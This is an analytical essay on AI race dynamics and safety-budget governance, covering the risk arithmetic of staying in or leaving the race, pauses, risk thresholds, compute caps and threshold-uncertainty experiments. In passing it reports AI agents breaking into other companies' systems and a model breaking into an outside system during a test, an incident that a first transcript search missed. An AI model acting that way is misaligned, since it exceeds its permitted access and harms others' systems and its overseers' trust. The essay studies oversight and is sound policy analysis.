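Suppose a careful company has a 40 percent chance of winning the race, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it wins and 15 percent if anyone else does. If it stays in the race, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15, or 11 percent, before counting any acceleration it causes. If it leaves, someone else will win, and the risk is 15 percent. Staying therefore does more harm than good if the acceleration adds more than 4 percentage points to the overall risk.

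This calculation assumes that the company's presence has no effect on anyone else. If its presence makes everyone hurry, the 11 percent must be multiplied by a number above 1, and staying is no longer better once that number reaches 15 ÷ 11, or about 1.36. The break-even point depends on how likely the company is to win and how much safer it really is.

| Chance that the careful company wins | Risk if it wins | Overall risk if it stays and nobody hurries | Break-even multiplier |
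|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 11% | 1.36 |
| 70% | 5% | 8% | 1.88 |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 1.07 |
| 40% | 10% | 13% | 1.15 |

A company with a 10 percent chance of winning can hardly justify staying in the race on these grounds, since a 7 percent increase in the overall risk would cancel the benefit. It would need to show that it also makes its rivals safer, which could bring the risk multiplier below 1.

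Nobody has measured the multiplier, but Gan's racing model illustrates it. With three equally careful companies, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, a pessimistic starting figure from the AI Futures Project. With two companies, it is 53 percent, because they put only 11 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. The third company therefore multiplies the risk by about 1.42, slightly more than the break-even point of 1.36.

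A fourth company raises the probability only from 75 to 81 percent, a multiplier of 1.08, and a fifth does not raise it at all, because the four are already racing as fast as the model allows. (These ratios understate the effect an extra company would have if risks were small, because a probability that is already high has little room to rise. Comparing accumulated hazards instead gives about 1.8 for the third company and 1.2 for the fourth, but the conclusions are the same.) With Gan's numbers, the careful company in the example should leave a field of three but stay in a field of four or five, because leaving the larger field would hardly slow the others down.

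These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, including the strength of competition, which nobody has measured. In the model, adding companies does not raise the total hazard at a given speed, so the multipliers reflect only the effect of companies moving faster.

A company could also stay in business but stop pushing the frontier. In Gan's model of three companies, if one cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce it to 6 percent. But if the commercial prize is small compared with what each company keeps even if it loses, rivals in the model respond to a slight cut by speeding up.

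The effect of a company's departure also depends on what happens to its chips and staff. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. A careful company might therefore reduce the risk a little by leaving and selling its chips to its rivals, if the fewer, larger firms that remained spent more of the total on safety.

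The safest arrangement in Gan's model has no leader. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### How long the leads are

Measurements of published models roughly fit Amodei's estimate that US developers rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months, a figure that includes American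 models such as Meta's. David Bellamy estimates that his institute's open model is about six months behind the leaders, which falls between those two averages.

These figures compare released models, so they understate how far ahead a developer is if it is holding back a finished model. A developer that releases its work quickly may have no hidden lead.

Gan's figures give a rough estimate of how much such leads reduce danger. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. By the same formula, seven months lowers it by about 45 percent and three months by about 23 percent. Gan chose the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment about what a safety regime could achieve, rather than measuring it. The calculation also leaves out the danger from existing models while the company waits.

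In the stay-or-leave example, the careful company's risk is a third of its rivals'. Achieving this only by using up its lead would take almost 13 months, far longer than the gap between leading US developers. A three-month lead would lower its risk only from 15 percent to about 11.6 percent. If it stayed, the overall risk would then be 13.6 percent, and staying would stop being better than leaving once its presence increased the risk by a tenth. So a company that wants to justify its place at the frontier has to be safer in its everyday work, because its likely lead is too short to make enough difference.

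### What developers did with the time

Anthropic had an early chance to use a lead when it finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. It held the model back, partly for fear of starting a race, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. OpenAI also waited to release GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and spent months testing and adjusting before the release in March 2023.

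The clearest recent case is Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model. If Amodei is right about how much of its lead the company lost through the delay, a frontier developer has given up some of its lead for caution at least once. But his is the only estimate of that loss, and postponing a release does not by itself slow the company's internal research.

OpenAI's repairs during its September pause are good evidence that a developer can make a model safer in a few weeks when it knows what kind of problem to look for. Learning to control a system much more capable than its developers would probably take longer, and no company has yet paused for a year to try.

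The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that commercial pressure works against longer delays. It also finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

### The 2023 argument that pauses backfire

Some opponents of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would make AI more dangerous. They said alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, and that earlier research without powerful models had achieved little. They also expected chips to keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended, and research to move to countries and companies with weaker safety rules. Some of them also thought alignment was going well and that GPT-4 could hardly be much better aligned.

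The point about weak models is much less persuasive today, though it was reasonable at the time and Amodei now says something similar about 2023. In a pause in late 2026, researchers would have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study, because they would have models whose agents have broken into other companies' systems. Those break-ins are also evidence against the optimism about alignment.

The argument about chips depends on the length of the pause. Its supporters assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. The same money would then buy about 15 percent more after six months and 16 times as much after ten years. But companies are also buying many more chips, and at the growth rate Gan assumes, compute would double even during a six-month pause.

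Slowing down from racing speed still makes Gan's companies safer, but only because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research achieved nothing, the opponents of a pause would be right.

The risk that less careful countries would overtake the leader during a pause depends on the size of the lead. The US lead over China is probably large enough for a joint pause of a few months, but not for one of several years unless China joined it. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, which is too short to show whether research would move abroad.

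## Whether anyone can tell how much of the budget is spent

A rule that allows a developer a 0.2 percent risk per year is useful only if someone can tell whether the developer's actual risk is 0.2 percent or 2 percent. To run a shared safety budget, an authority would need a limit, an estimate of each developer's risk for the same harm and period, and a way for outsiders to check the estimates. The limit is the easiest of these because people can simply choose a number.

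### Choosing the number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare several ways to state a limit. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon, that calls for extra safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They advise companies to choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would breach it, and base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

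A company that sets its risk limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues warn that the company then has a reason to produce a low risk estimate.

British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a developer whose share of the budget is a 0.2 percent risk per year exposes each person to 20 times the upper nuclear limit. The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent a month for each company would allow more than 1,100 times that limit.

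Lawmakers have mostly avoided probabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires companies to define risk tiers by what models can do, and leaves risk estimates optional. California's Senate Bill 53 also calls for thresholds based on capabilities. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

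Even if the limit were well chosen, people would still disagree about whether the industry was within it. Evan Hubinger's estimate is equivalent to just over 1 percent a year, while the AI Futures Project's pessimistic figure for a race is 75 percent. The press usually quotes Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent without an end date. That range exceeds a budget of 1 percent if it is spread over ten years (1.1 to 2.8 percent a year) but not if it is spread over fifty (0.2 to 0.6 percent).

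### Ratings in words

Developers publish assessments of their own risk. The longest is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, which grades its main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic is less confident in it because models now score so well on the company's best tests that the tests provide little information.

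A phrase like "very unlikely" is hard to translate into a probability. Anthropic applies it to the possibility that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, two of which it says make this "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden misalignment starts at even odds and that each argument alone would halve those odds. The chance falls to about 6 percent if the arguments are independent, but only to 33 percent if all four rest on the same evidence.

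Outside reviewers have accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its reasoning. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

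That reassurance was weaker than it seemed at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of the same model had broken into an outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed it, and staff found the transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, but an authority that had relied on its first count would have missed the January incident.

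METR was harsher about Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind the claim for its small sample, its wording, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

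Reviewers also assessed the August rating for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

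When reviewers accept a conclusion but not the argument for it, they are relying on other knowledge, such as what the model cannot yet do. That knowledge will help less as models improve.

A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard is not working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. The blog post on the risk report says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after the fact. Anyone who had entered the original rating in a shared budget would have had to correct the total.

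### Why the ratings cannot be added

Developers use similar words to rate different things. OpenAI uses "High" to describe what a model can do before safeguards, whereas Anthropic uses "low" to describe the harm it expects after them. A model that OpenAI rates "High" could therefore be safer than one whose risk Anthropic rates "low".

Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether its AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. The same model could add a lot of risk by one of these measures and almost none by another. The reports also omit some risks. Anthropic limited its February assessment to a small number of catastrophic risks.

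Translating the words into numbers would be enough only if the numbers were fairly precise. Suppose all five developers rate their risk "low", and everyone agrees that this means between 0.01 and 1 percent a year. The total is then between 0.05 and 4.9 percent, so with a budget of 1 percent, the industry might have spent anywhere from a twentieth of it to nearly five times it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards a common scale. In this pilot, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks for the risk that AI agents inside each company would go rogue. The pilot covered only this kind of danger and did not include xAI, but an authority could extend it to other dangers and to xAI.

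Even with better statistics, it would be hard to tell how much of the budget is spent. *CENTRY* infers a system's risk from its behaviour because the risk can't be observed directly, and it treats the sum of the component risks as only an approximation because the components interact. Companies also interact, so adding up their risks would be approximate too, and they can withhold the data needed to estimate them.

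### Computing power as a stand-in

An authority could track something easier to measure than risk. The usual candidate is computing power, because a regulator can measure it and forecast it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

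Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. Compute is an imperfect proxy partly because algorithms improve. Suppose that each year researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability (an invented rate). After three years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. A regulator would have to halve the cap each year to keep the permitted capability constant, which would require knowing about methods that companies keep secret.

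Training compute also doesn't measure how people use a model after training. In a ChinaTalk discussion of the attack on Hugging Face, the AI writer Nathan Lambert was not very surprised that a persistent model did strange things when its operators removed its guardrails, ran a thousand copies and gave them a very hard task. All of this happened after training. Similarly, Anthropic's models had used the same training compute whether or not the filters for biological weapons were on.

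Anthropic does not plan to release a model it calls "Model 2", which according to Axios appears more powerful than its Mythos model. A compute threshold would catch such a model even though a count of public releases would miss it. But the threshold would not show whether the company's staff used the model for a few tests or to run most of their research.

A threshold for each model also doesn't limit a developer's total, as a budget would. A developer could train ten models with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations each and keep every one below the EU's threshold, although together they would use nine times that amount. A regulator could instead cap the total compute that each developer uses for training and running models. Compute would be much easier to check than risk, and the cap would limit one important source of growth in danger, but it would still treat careless and careful developers alike.

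### Limits on pace

Pacing would require a regulator to measure how fast capabilities are growing, but seemingly not how much of the budget is spent. Amodei has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in its research. The wait is simple to time, but it is hard to decide which models count as much more capable. If the wait applied only to improvements of more than 5 percent, a developer could make ten successive improvements of 3 percent each and finish 34 percent ahead without ever waiting. To prevent this, the rule would have to measure progress from a fixed starting point.

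Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pausing" as a goal. His objection has considerable merit. Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic considered Model 2 better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, so whether it moved the frontier depends on how much weight each area gets. Outsiders may also not know that the strongest model exists.

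Comparing a developer with its own past is easier than ranking all developers. Embedded evaluators could run the same private tests every month, and the perplexity figures that OpenAI has decided to publish would provide a partial check. These measurements would show whether a developer had slowed down, but not how much of the budget it had spent, because an industry that imposes a risk of 5 percent a year may go on imposing it after it stops improving its models.

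### An uncertain threshold in the laboratory

Uncertainty might also make developers less willing to hold back. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

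Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, both non-binding. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For others, a wheel spun after everyone had contributed determined the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
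|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed and pledged more than when it was known, but gave about half as much.

The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who gives 14 saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to that student. With the €0.05 payment, the chip returns €0.20 for the €1 it costs. That chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten would gain if everyone bought more, but each does better by letting the others buy them.

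By the same reasoning, cooperation should survive a little uncertainty. One chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, so a loss of €15 is enough to sustain cooperation only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using five ranges with 100 students for each.

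| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, about where the theory predicted. So better information helps little until it is very good.

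Better information may also come too late. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere between $0 and $240, then got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold within 10 percent of $120 increased cooperation, though not reliably, while one that put it within 30 percent did not increase cooperation.

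Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found the worst results when players did not even know how likely each threshold was, which is closer to the situation with AI. A review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that not every study finds this extra effect. In the same experiment, early signs that some players were willing to contribute helped groups cooperate, which slightly supports the case for developers going first.

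### Whether this applies to a chosen limit

The game imposed a threshold on the students, whereas people would choose the limit of a shared safety budget and would know exactly where it was. Developers would therefore know their limit, like the students in the first row of each table, but they would lack those students' reason to cooperate. Missing the target cost each of those students €15, while exceeding a chosen limit carries no penalty by itself.

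Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note that the Copenhagen Accord was the first climate agreement to recognise a limit, of 2°C. In their 2012 paper, they write that the cuts countries then pledged virtually guaranteed that the world would exceed it.

Without a penalty, a developer is in much the same position as a student facing an uncertain threshold, because it alone bears the burden of a cut that helps everyone. But even a developer's first cut reduces the danger, whereas the students' first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss.

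Even if an authority attached a penalty to the limit, inaccurate measurement would make the threshold uncertain again. If the threshold is exactly 150 chips but the person counting them may be off by up to 50 in either direction, the students face the same odds as if the threshold were somewhere between 100 and 200. Developers would likewise have less reason to make a costly cut if it probably wouldn't change the authority's finding.

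The authority could compensate with a larger penalty. In the 2012 game, a loss of €95 each instead of €15 would have made cooperation stable despite the widest range. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate enforcement when uncertainty is large, citing the trade restrictions that made the ozone treaty work. For AI, though, a huge penalty based on a poor estimate could easily fall on an industry that had kept within its limit.

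The experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how companies behave. The students played for a few euros and could not sue, inspect or publicly shame each other. Five developers that deal with each other for years might do better. An uncertain limit is also better than no limit. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

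### What to do without a measurement

A developer that accepts a share of 0.2 percent could leave a margin of safety for error in its risk estimate. If its best estimate of its own risk is exactly 0.2 percent, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.2 or 2 percent, its average risk is 0.74 percent, almost four times its share. To bring the average down to 0.2 percent, it would have to aim for a best estimate of about 0.054 percent. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the target would be about 0.006 percent. A company whose own staff put the danger in whole percentages would in effect have to stop to keep a margin like that.

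Alternatively, a developer can follow rules of conduct that outsiders can check without estimating risk. It might promise never to run a model without its filters, to keep each new model out of its own research for a fixed number of weeks, and to pause after a break-in until evaluators agree on the cause. An inspector can check whether a filter is on, and routine inspections would probably have caught Anthropic's gap before eleven months had passed. Many industries combine such rules with numerical risk thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, these industries forbid risks above an upper threshold. Below it, they require companies to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard that critics find vague.

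Rules of conduct, like a limit on each reactor, do not cap the total. An authority would have to tighten them as more companies reached the frontier or models became more dangerous, and it could decide when to do so from a rough estimate of the total.

Under the strictest rule, a developer may use none of the budget until it can show that it is within its share. This seems right to put the burden of proof on the party that creates the danger, but if the proof must be a precise probability, no company could meet it, even one whose models are plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe. A fairer test would let a developer continue below a stated capability level and require it to stop above that level until outside reviewers accept both its evidence and its conclusion. Anthropic's February case on automated research would have failed that test, although METR agreed that the risk was very low.
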